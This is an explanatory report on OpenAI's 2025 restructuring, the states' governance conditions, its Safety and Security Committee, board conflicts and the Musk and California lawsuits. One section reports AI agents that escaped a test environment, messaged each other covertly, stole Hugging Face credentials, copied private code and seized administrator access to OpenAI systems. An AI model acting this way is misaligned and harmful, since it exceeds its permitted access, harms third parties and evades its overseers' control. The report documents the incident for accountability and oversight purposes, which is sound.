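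The uncertainty about OpenAI's future matters as much as its average value. Suppose that OpenAI has a one-in-ten chance of paying out $5 trillion and otherwise pays nothing. The average payout is $500 billion, and a 26% share of that is $130 billion. But under the caps, the nonprofit would receive an average of about $473 billion, because it would get nearly all of the $5 trillion if that were paid out.

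Mowshowitz believes that most of OpenAI's expected profits lie in such extreme outcomes. He put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and thought a case could be made for over $500 billion. The lower figure is possible if OpenAI's value depends heavily on a small chance of enormous success. The higher figure exceeds investors' $500 billion valuation of the whole company at the time, so it makes sense only if they were greatly undervaluing OpenAI.

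Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* proposed estimating what OpenAI would be worth with the caps still in place and charging the company at least the difference. However, by 2025 investors expected the caps to be removed, so there was no market price for a capped OpenAI. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, and OpenAI's board had its own advisers. But OpenAI has not disclosed the caps that applied just before the change, so outsiders cannot check whether the price was fair.

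### The deal of October 2025

The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the stock, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. Other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%. All shareholders now owned ordinary stock with no limit on returns.

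The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. It gets these shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares increases the further the price is above that level. OpenAI has not published the formula. Obsolete cites a report in The Information that the extra shares could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI reached a valuation of $5 trillion. In the table above, the Foundation's shortfall at that valuation is about $3.4 trillion, so the warrant would cover only a small part of it.

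Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant would tempt the Foundation to favour speed over caution. The concern is fair for any large shareholding, but the warrant depends on the share price in 2040, which a reckless product launch in 2026 could easily reduce.

Microsoft had good reason to approve the deal, because OpenAI can no longer cut Microsoft off from later models by declaring that it has reached AGI. An independent panel of experts must verify any such declaration, and even then Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods last until the panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first. OpenAI (2025) did not say in its announcement who would choose the panel.

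OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing and let OpenAI develop some products with other companies. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI without OpenAI. The nonprofit lost substantial power, because its board had once been able to keep AGI out of commercial hands and could now do so only through its remaining powers over safety and over the PBC's directors.

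### The states' conditions

The California Attorney General's Office set out the state's terms in its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI also signed. Delaware issued a statement of no objection based on largely the same commitments. A San Francisco court decides disputes under the memorandum, and neither side can end the agreement alone. It binds only the state and OpenAI, so employees and members of the public can report a breach but cannot sue under the memorandum. It lists no fines, so the state would normally have to ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply.

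The Foundation holds Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create other shares that carry a vote on directors.

The other stockholders have limited power to remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain, the PBC's certificate allows stockholders to dismiss up to a third of the directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. If the Foundation voted its 26% against, the holders of about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to vote in favour. This is unlikely, but becomes easier if OpenAI issues new shares and the Foundation's percentage falls. The Foundation would still choose the replacements.

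Class N does not give the Foundation a direct vote on the chief executive. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors to dismiss him, according to an analysis by David Schizer, Musk's expert witness, described in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). In 2023 a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The Foundation's directors could avoid the two-thirds requirement by first replacing the PBC's directors, but most of the PBC's directors also sit on the Foundation's board.

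If the Foundation failed to remove a PBC director who was undermining the mission, an attorney general could sue the Foundation's board for breach of duty. The conditions do not specify what would justify removal. The board may also give up the Foundation's Class N shares, which would end the Foundation's control of the PBC. The Foundation would probably have to notify California first, since it must do so before agreeing to a change of control.

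The PBC's certificate of incorporation requires its directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding "safety and security issues". This rule replaces the usual balancing duty, so a board that learned a model could help with cyberattacks could not weigh the danger against stockholders' lost profits. The board could still argue that OpenAI needed the revenue to stay at the forefront of AI, and that staying there served the mission.

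The conditions do not define "safety or security issue". Releasing a dangerous model clearly raises one, but it is less obvious whether the rule covers advertising to teenagers or lobbying against AI laws. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI had still not publicly explained by September 2026 how it interpreted the phrase. The Foundation can replace directors who break the rule, and the attorneys general can go to court. Stockholders have little reason to enforce a rule that excludes their own interests.

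The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk tests. OpenAI also promised a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the public benefit corporation's (PBC's) actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the PBC, but he can attend its board meetings and must receive the information its directors get.

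The committee can stop a model's release, but no particular test result obliges it to. If it approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons, an attorney general could argue that its members had breached their duty to the mission. The attorney general would need to know what the committee had been told and why it approved the release. A document from September 2024 sets out the committee's powers in more detail, but OpenAI has not published it. Only the chair must stay off the PBC's board, so every other member can also be a director of the company whose releases the committee reviews.

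When the deal closed, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the PBC's board, and OpenAI had one year to add a second such director. Either state can easily check whether OpenAI has done so. However, two directors cannot outvote the rest, and the conditions set no qualifications for the second. Directors who serve on both boards must attend annual training on their separate duties, and the PBC's own compliance officer gives part of that training.

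A majority of the PBC's directors must also be independent, meaning they are not employees and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The PBC's board decides who meets this standard. Obsolete noted that Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi all ran businesses that were customers of OpenAI or could benefit from its commercial success, yet OpenAI counted all three as independent.

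At least once a year, the PBC must publish a report that demonstrates its progress toward the mission. Delaware law alone would have required a report only to stockholders. California could go to court if the PBC did not publish its report. A vague or flattering report would be harder to challenge, because the memorandum does not specify how to measure progress or require an audit.

The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, weaker Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days begin once the notice is complete, and the Foundation pays for any experts the state hires to review it. Delaware must receive advance notice of significant changes in governance. Neither requirement gives the state a veto, so an attorney general who objected would have to persuade a court.

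Neither state gets automatic notice of a new model or a safety incident. California officials can ask about both in meetings with the PBC's senior managers, who must be available every quarter, and with members of the Foundation's board, who must be available twice a year. OpenAI must provide "timely information" for these meetings, but how much it reveals will depend partly on what the officials know to ask.

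### Did the charity keep control?

The attorneys general presented the outcome as a success. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritised safety (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). His Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, emphasised the rule that puts safety and security first. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that the Foundation had become one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations ever and would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society from AI's risks, but he did not say by when it would spend the money.

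Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in 2023, but Weissman had written in his letter for Public Citizen that the for-profit ended up effectively firing the board. He had also warned that the new arrangement could leave OpenAI less accountable than an ordinary company. Only the Foundation can appoint the PBC's directors, and the two boards have nearly the same members.

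The critics' objections differed. Mowshowitz, who called the financial terms a theft, was "reasonably happy" with the provisions on control and thought they might matter more than the money if OpenAI respected them. Not For Private Gain considered the result much better than the December plan but weaker than the previous structure, under which the nonprofit had managed the whole business and the mission had come first in every decision. The charity kept only part of what it already had, which looks like a success for the states only when compared with the December plan, which OpenAI wrote.

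The Foundation has real legal control over the PBC. Its directors can replace the PBC's board and stop a release without asking investors, and the states can sue them if they betray the mission. But the directors may not use these powers, since almost all of them also run the company they are supposed to supervise. More directors without a role at the PBC would have helped, and investors who had accepted the Foundation's control would probably not have refused to fund OpenAI over this.

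The case for the financial terms is weaker. The Foundation gained shares it could sell long before any investor would have reached a cap, and a charity may reasonably prefer $130 billion in stock to a larger but very uncertain sum. But OpenAI removed the caps for existing investors as well as new ones. Mowshowitz accepts that new investors might have insisted on uncapped shares, but sees no reason to give the same benefit to people who had already invested under a cap. He also doubts that investors who had bought in at valuations below $200 billion would have asked for their money back when the company was worth $500 billion. Microsoft could have refused its consent. That may explain why OpenAI gave it better terms, but it does not make the exchange fair to the charity.

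No court decided whether the restructuring served OpenAI's charitable purpose. Legal experts told Obsolete that the law required OpenAI to prove that it did, but the only officials who could readily enforce this requirement, the two states' attorneys general, chose to negotiate. Both are elected, and California had an economic interest in keeping OpenAI in the state. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had privately raised the possibility of leaving, although Altman said he had told Bonta that the company would not make such a threat. The memorandum opens with several paragraphs on jobs, growth and tax revenue, and its first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in California.

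Frazier thought that two state officials should not have to settle such an important matter, and proposed that Congress approve the structure of leading AI companies instead. Congress might bring more resources, but it would face the same pressure from a large employer. The attorneys general had the most influence while OpenAI was waiting for their decision. Once the deal had closed, they could no longer delay funding that OpenAI needed, and would have to prove in court that it had broken its commitments.

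## OpenAI's first year under the states' conditions, October 2025 to late 2026

The fullest public checks on whether OpenAI has kept the states' conditions come from campaigners. Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed 20 commitments in a September report signed by five people from two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. That autumn the website *OpenAI Report Card* graded the company's first year under the conditions. Its creators had complained to California's attorney general in May about the board's structure. Both sets of campaigners want stricter oversight of OpenAI, so the facts they collected are more useful than the grades they gave.

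Not For Private Gain judged that OpenAI had met five commitments and partly met one, on reducing risks to teenagers. It presumed that OpenAI had met another eight, because nothing public suggested otherwise. It listed three as possible breaches and left three undecided. The group identified no certain breach, but for many commitments the relevant facts are private, so an outsider could not have found one.

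| Commitment | On record by September 2026 | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and can remove the PBC's directors | It still holds the shares that carry this power | Whether the power will survive a stock-market listing, which OpenAI plans for 2027 or sooner |
| The PBC publishes the Charter | The Charter is on OpenAI's website | How OpenAI would carry out its promise to stop competing with a safer project |
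| The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has a contractual right of approval | The committee exists | The contract's wording, and whether it is in force |
| The PBC gives the Foundation staff and resources free of charge | Nothing specific | The terms, and what the PBC has supplied |
| Three PBC board committees consist only of independent directors | Nothing | Whether the committees exist and who sits on them |
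| Managers and directors meet state officials regularly | Nothing | How often they meet and what they discuss |

Managers may speak more freely about an unreleased model if the meetings with state officials are private. Secrecy about who sits on a board committee is harder to justify.

The campaigners disagree about whether OpenAI has kept its commitment on the mission. *OpenAI Report Card* faults OpenAI for removing safety from its mission statement, a change that Gioino (2026) dates to the restructuring. Not For Private Gain counts the commitment as met. Not For Private Gain has the better legal argument, because the states required only that the restructuring leave the mission unchanged, and OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 had already left out the word "safely". The attorneys general also hold that a mission to benefit humanity includes deploying AI safely.

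### The committee's two requests for delay

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified on 12 May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions it had held models back by asking for information or more data before its final review. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter added that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

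This is more than most outsiders had known about the committee, and it is evidence against the view that the Foundation has no real control. A company that expects the committee to ask for missing data also has a reason to do the tests first. But Kolter did not say in his testimony which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, or when it made the requests. The committee already had its powers in September 2024, more than a year before the states' conditions, so one or both of the delays may have come before the conditions.

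The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that the delays were short and did little commercial harm. Managers have little reason to resist a week's delay to finish a safety test. A six-month delay while a competitor takes the market would show whether the committee could withstand pressure from investors and staff, but there is no record that it has tried to impose one.

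The public learned about the delays only because a competitor sued OpenAI and his lawyers questioned Kolter under oath. The states' conditions do not require the committee to publish its decisions. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, reported in September that the committee had the final say on releasing models such as Astra, which OpenAI had deployed the week before. Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's safety incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of them.

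### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. About 700 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, took part. They stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible.

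OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for two months. Agents that were supposed to work separately had been exchanging messages since 12 May. A team noticed this that month but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed cybersecurity testing three days later. One employee later admitted that related incidents had "been happening for a while". OpenAI acknowledged that it had not run its usual monitoring of the models' reasoning on these tests.

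Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack. OpenAI wrote in July that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. Reuters' sources, cited by Not For Private Gain, said that the company took a week to realise that its own models had carried out the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face went public on 16 July. Both accounts could be true if the security team noticed the activity but did not connect it to Hugging Face. If Reuters' sources are right, OpenAI's leaders learned of the attack between 16 and 21 July. It is unclear when they first heard about the warnings in May and June.

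Even less is known about the SSC's role before the attack. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures, or whether it had any part in the decision to resume testing. After the attack, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing OpenAI's review. OpenAI wrote that it had imposed new security controls "at the cost of research velocity" and was regularly briefing the committee on them. The day before the spokesperson's statement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating.

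OpenAI was later more open. In August it published a technical report whose main findings had been checked by the security company CrowdStrike. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, assessed the models' behaviour and published their own findings (OpenAI). OpenAI also kept a significant number of its training and testing jobs for Astra paused until they met a higher security standard. This delayed its work, which is some evidence that the company prioritised safety once it understood what had happened.

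Not For Private Gain listed OpenAI as possibly in breach of the rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions. The incident is weak evidence of a breach. The rule applies to the PBC's directors, but employees made the known decisions to continue testing, and they may simply have misjudged the danger. If the warnings never reached the board, the directors had nothing to decide. The more serious problem is that the rule has no effect on decisions that staff do not bring to the directors, and the conditions do not specify which warnings staff must pass on.

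The SSC's best-known power, halting a release, would not have helped either, because the model that mainly drove the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The committee also oversees safety practices during development, and it could have required better isolation or monitoring. But the company only has to come to the committee for a final review before a release, so during development the committee depends on someone telling it about a problem.

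### Who keeps the committee informed

The members of the SSC are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. In August it described its team as "still small" and advertised more than 20 jobs. It named heads of grant operations, recruitment and work on Alzheimer's disease, and chiefs of staff for its AI resilience and life sciences programmes. None of these posts was for overseeing the PBC.

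Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, may not see this as a gap. When a lawyer asked him at Musk's trial whether the Foundation had staff for AI safety research, he replied that the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, so he may not have been describing oversight, but his answer fits the Foundation's hiring. The committee may be borrowing experts from the PBC, which has to supply the Foundation with staff, but those experts would be checking the work of their own managers and colleagues. Twenty specialists at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, or 2% of the $1 billion the Foundation planned to spend in the year from March 2026.

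The committee also depends on safety staff who are willing to report bad news, and Not For Private Gain noted significant turnover among them. In July, OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the role. An executive with both jobs can act quickly on a safety problem, but also has to answer for slow research.

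*OpenAI Report Card* overstates how many safety teams OpenAI has dissolved since the restructuring. It counts four, but the dissolutions it describes took place over about two years, and at least one of the teams, AGI Readiness, was dissolved in 2024, before the restructuring.

OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers in October. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI. He said he was told he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. According to AP, OpenAI said that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. OpenAI gave no details.

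The researchers addressed their reply to the SSC and two other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and wrote that internal policies had been changing during the investigation. Balesni said he had talked to board members and senior executives about his work with outside organisations. Jasmine Wang wrote that she had accidentally opened a sensitive email because the IT department had not removed her access to an executive's account, and that she had reported it within minutes.

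Without OpenAI's evidence, an outsider cannot judge who is right. A company that holds dangerous technical secrets must be able to dismiss people who mishandle them. But if the rules were as unclear as the researchers claim, other employees will probably share less with outside investigators than the rules allow, so the committee will learn less.

The researchers' first recommendation was that OpenAI keep its promise to let independent safety assessors work inside the company. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had begun to do so. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring systems, under protocols that cover disputes and the publication of findings. The states' conditions did not require these assessments. The assessments could help the committee more than any of the formal powers it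 gained in 2025, provided the assessors can take their findings directly to its members.

### Eleven directors, two of them separate

The overlap between the Foundation's board and the PBC's board grew before it shrank. On 21 July 2026, the day it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that David Vélez and Robin Vince would join both boards. Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank and Vince runs BNY, and both banks are OpenAI customers. The Foundation then had ten directors, and all but Kolter also served on the PBC's board.

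On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He is a non-voting observer on the PBC's board, so he counts as the second separate director, and OpenAI met the states' condition seven weeks before the late-October deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* nevertheless calls the appointment last-minute and suggests it may have been a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack. Nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards.

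The choice of person matters more here than the number. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He can probably follow a technical argument about a model's safety without relying on the company's summary. He was also openly critical when he joined, writing in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

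Two months later he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% and said of the laboratories' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). A director who says this in public is not controlled by the company. But he has one of eleven votes on the Foundation's board and cannot stop the work unless colleagues who also have duties to the PBC agree with him. If OpenAI carries on, outsiders will not be able to tell whether he failed to persuade the committee or never asked it to act.

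Christiano remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced AI models. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) noted criticism that AI companies recruit officials to influence regulation. Christiano has promised to stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his government role. This deals with the conflict of interest but removes one of the government's experts from the work he knew best.

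In the same statement, Christiano asked the world to judge OpenAI and its rivals by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Most of the SSC's work to date would not meet that standard, because nobody outside OpenAI can check it.

Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that when directors sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thought the 2025 settlement protected the mission better than OpenAI's earlier plan.

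### Directors with stakes in OpenAI's suppliers

Personal investments can divide loyalties too, as serving on both boards can. Evidence in Musk's lawsuit showed that Sam Altman held stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that did business with OpenAI. The largest, about $1.7 billion, was in Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company that OpenAI was negotiating to buy electricity from. About two months after OpenAI accepted the states' conditions, it signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras. Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held Cerebras shares, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

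Other directors have ties to OpenAI's business rather than a known stake in a supplier. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds customer service chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo also runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. Not For Private Gain found such commercial ties for six of the ten directors on the Foundation's board before Christiano joined, including Altman, Vélez and Vince.

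*OpenAI Report Card* calls these dealings a pattern of self-dealing, which goes further than the evidence. The documents show who held stakes, but a company may lawfully buy from a business its chief executive partly owns if directors without a stake know about the interest and approve the deal, or if the terms are fair. The Cerebras contract may have been a good one, since OpenAI was short of computing power and had few possible suppliers. Judging it would require knowing who negotiated it, which directors abstained and what other suppliers had offered.

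OpenAI's defence depends mainly on how independence is defined. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so on a narrow definition every other director is independent and the PBC easily meets the requirement for an independent majority. The PBC's board decides who counts as independent, and OpenAI had already counted Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi as independent in 2025. This defence addresses compliance but not the underlying suspicion, because the directors are judging their own colleagues. OpenAI has a conflict-of-interest policy but has not disclosed its details.

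Officials outside California and Delaware, the states that set the conditions, took up the matter. The House Oversight Committee opened an investigation in May 2026, and ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sold shares to the public. The commission regulates US stock markets and protects investors. If OpenAI overpaid a company that Altman partly owns, the Foundation would lose money as a stockholder too, but the Foundation's directors or the attorneys general of California and Delaware would be responsible for pursuing the charity's loss.

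Other inquiries concerned safety. By early September the California attorney general, who would sue OpenAI in November, was investigating the Hugging Face incident. In October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Unlike the Foundation's part-time directors, these agencies have full-time investigators and can compel companies to hand over documents.

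### The Foundation's first accounts

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it as the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. A tax filing obtained by The New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) valued the Foundation's interest in the PBC at about $167 billion on 31 December 2025. Of this, $140.2 billion was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares, presumably the warrant it received in the restructuring. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations during the year.

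The Foundation's 2025 grants equalled about 0.025% of its assets, but it received its shares only in late October and cannot spend them until it sells them or borrows against them. Its target of at least $1 billion for the following year is a better measure, at about 0.6% of its year-end holdings. US law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% a year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation.

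A new charity that spent $8 billion quickly would waste a lot of it, and if its shares keep rising in value, they will fund more grants later. But Altman said in August that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If the Foundation's directors believe him, money for reducing the risks of AGI is worth far more now than in ten years.

Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the Foundation will pay for things the company would otherwise have bought. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, which helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to pay for their memberships from their commercial businesses. OpenAI has also proposed that AI companies give the US government 5% of their shares, without explaining whether its own contribution would come from the Foundation's holding. If it did,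 the charity would bear a cost that other stockholders would not.

The Foundation's percentage stake in OpenAI may already have fallen. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's 26% became about 22.3%, worth around $190 billion. This dilution would not affect its right to appoint the PBC's directors, but it would make it slightly easier for the other stockholders to remove some of them. If the Foundation objected, they would now need about 86% of the shares it does not hold, down from 90%. A large public share sale would lower that figure again.

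### The missing mission report

The condition most useful to outsiders requires the PBC to publish an annual report on OpenAI's progress toward its mission. On Not For Private Gain's reading, the first report was due around late October 2026, a year after the restructuring. None had appeared by September. The OpenAI Foundation's news list that autumn included appointments, grants and a recruitment notice, but no mission report. The PBC could publish the report elsewhere, but there is no public sign that it did so by the anniversary.

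Not For Private Gain had asked for the report to cover eight topics, including the SSC's part in the decisions before the Hugging Face attack, its staff numbers and budget, and whether it had reviewed OpenAI's February 2026 contract with the Pentagon. Knowing whether the SSC reviewed the contract would help settle what OpenAI counts as a "safety and security" issue, since the committee's right of approval covers only such issues. OpenAI could answer most of these questions in a few pages without revealing anything useful to an attacker, but the conditions do not require it to, because they largely let the company decide what the report contains.

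## Founders and governments take OpenAI to court, 2024 to 2026

The 2025 conditions leave most of the checking to OpenAI's own directors and to state officials who meet them in private. Anyone else who thinks OpenAI has broken its promises needs a law that gives them a claim. Elon Musk sued as a donor, under charity law, and lost in May 2026 because he had waited too long. That November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued under consumer and nuisance laws that apply to any business in the state. Since January 2026, California has also been able to penalise a large AI developer under a statute, SB 53, for breaking its own published safety rules.

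### A donor's claim

Musk first sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court in February 2024, then sued again in federal court on 5 August that year. Two claims against OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman reached the jury. The first was breach of charitable trust, in which Musk alleged that they had used his $38 million in donations to build a for-profit business worth $800 billion. The second was unjust enrichment, a claim to recover gains that the defendants could not fairly keep. His lawyers pointed to Brockman's stake in the company, which Law360 put at $30 billion. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach by investing.

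Musk wanted $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure to be unwound (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). He also asked the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). An attorney general suing on the charity's behalf could have sought much the same remedies.

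Donors usually cannot enforce the terms of a completed gift, so Musk's lawyers relied on a statute about charities that ask for money. MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) summarises the argument over whether OpenAI and Altman had "solicited" his donations. Musk's side argued that the statute gave him a claim if they had solicited the money and then misused it.

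Musk had fairly good evidence that a charitable trust existed. In 2015 Altman texted him to ask for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later Altman described his plan for a "pure play" nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers argued that none of this was specific enough to create a charitable trust. The case ended without resolving the dispute, so it is still unclear how much such an exchange protects a donor.

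Musk had also named Bonta as a party. In early 2025 Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from the case, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). He cited the Eleventh Amendment, which protects states from most lawsuits in federal court, and argued that Musk had no valid claim against him. Bonta was already investigating OpenAI's restructuring, and the California Attorney General's Office later said the investigation had lasted a year and a half. Although he had the clearest right of anyone in California to sue over OpenAI's charitable assets, he chose to negotiate.

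### Three weeks of testimony

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026 before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers and nine jurors. OpenAI's founders, former directors and Microsoft's chief executive testified about its early years, Altman's dismissal and Microsoft's money. The judge kept AI safety largely out of the arguments, repeatedly stopping both sides from discussing it at length and not letting the lawyers respond when jurors asked about it. She said a federal court might one day hear a case about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial".

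Her ruling fitted the claims, which concerned the use of a charity's assets. But although the trial was the most thorough public questioning of OpenAI's leaders so far, little of it covered whether they were developing AI safely.

On 18 May the jurors deliberated for less than two hours. They found unanimously that Musk had brought both claims too late, and did not go beyond the first question on the verdict form. The verdict was advisory, so the judge could have rejected it, but she accepted it at once and dismissed the whole case, including the claim against Microsoft. A hearing on remedies was already under way. The first witness, C. Paul Wazzan, had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations and had been testifying for an hour when the clerk interrupted with news of the verdict, the Daily Journal reported.

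### Why Musk was too late

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, and he filed his federal suit in August 2024. As IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* explains, he lost because he knew, or reasonably should have known, about OpenAI's move towards a for-profit structure years before he sued. The cutoff for that knowledge was August 2021.

OpenAI argued that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he was not aware of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in early 2023. He said this investment had removed the caps on investors' profits, but OpenAI did not abolish the caps until 2025.

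The jury's answer is easy to defend, because OpenAI had publicly announced the for-profit company and Microsoft's first $1 billion investment, and Musk had complained on Twitter about the GPT-3 licence in September 2020, eleven months before the cutoff date. Musk had some argument about secrecy, since OpenAI had kept quiet about Microsoft's veto and its 2021 investment, but the limitation period can start before a plaintiff knows every detail.

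Musk called the result "a calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called it substantive and said Musk had been saving his claims to use as a weapon against a competitor. Courts have deadlines partly to prevent that, and partly because memories fade. But Savitt overstated the verdict when he told reporters that the jury had found Musk's accusations to be "stories, not facts". The jurors had answered only a question about dates. They did not consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself behaved badly by hiring away its staff for a rival company.

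As a result, no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its mission, or whether the 2019 partnership, the licence to Microsoft and the later investments were all proper uses of a charity's assets.

The deadline for suing makes a gradual change especially hard to challenge. OpenAI moved away from its original structure in steps between 2019 and 2025. If a donor had sued in 2019, OpenAI would have answered that the nonprofit still controlled everything and that investors' profits were capped. By the time those answers had become less convincing, it was too late to sue over the first steps. An attorney general can follow such a change through subpoenas and meetings, but a donor has to rely on what the charity announces.

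Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to Goldman, the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult to win because when Musk should have known is a question of fact, and she thought "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding. No ruling on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026. If Musk won, he would probably get another trial rather than a finding that OpenAI had broken its trust.

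### California's case

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court over the July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its first page. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state act against something that interferes with rights shared by a whole community, such as the pollution of a river.

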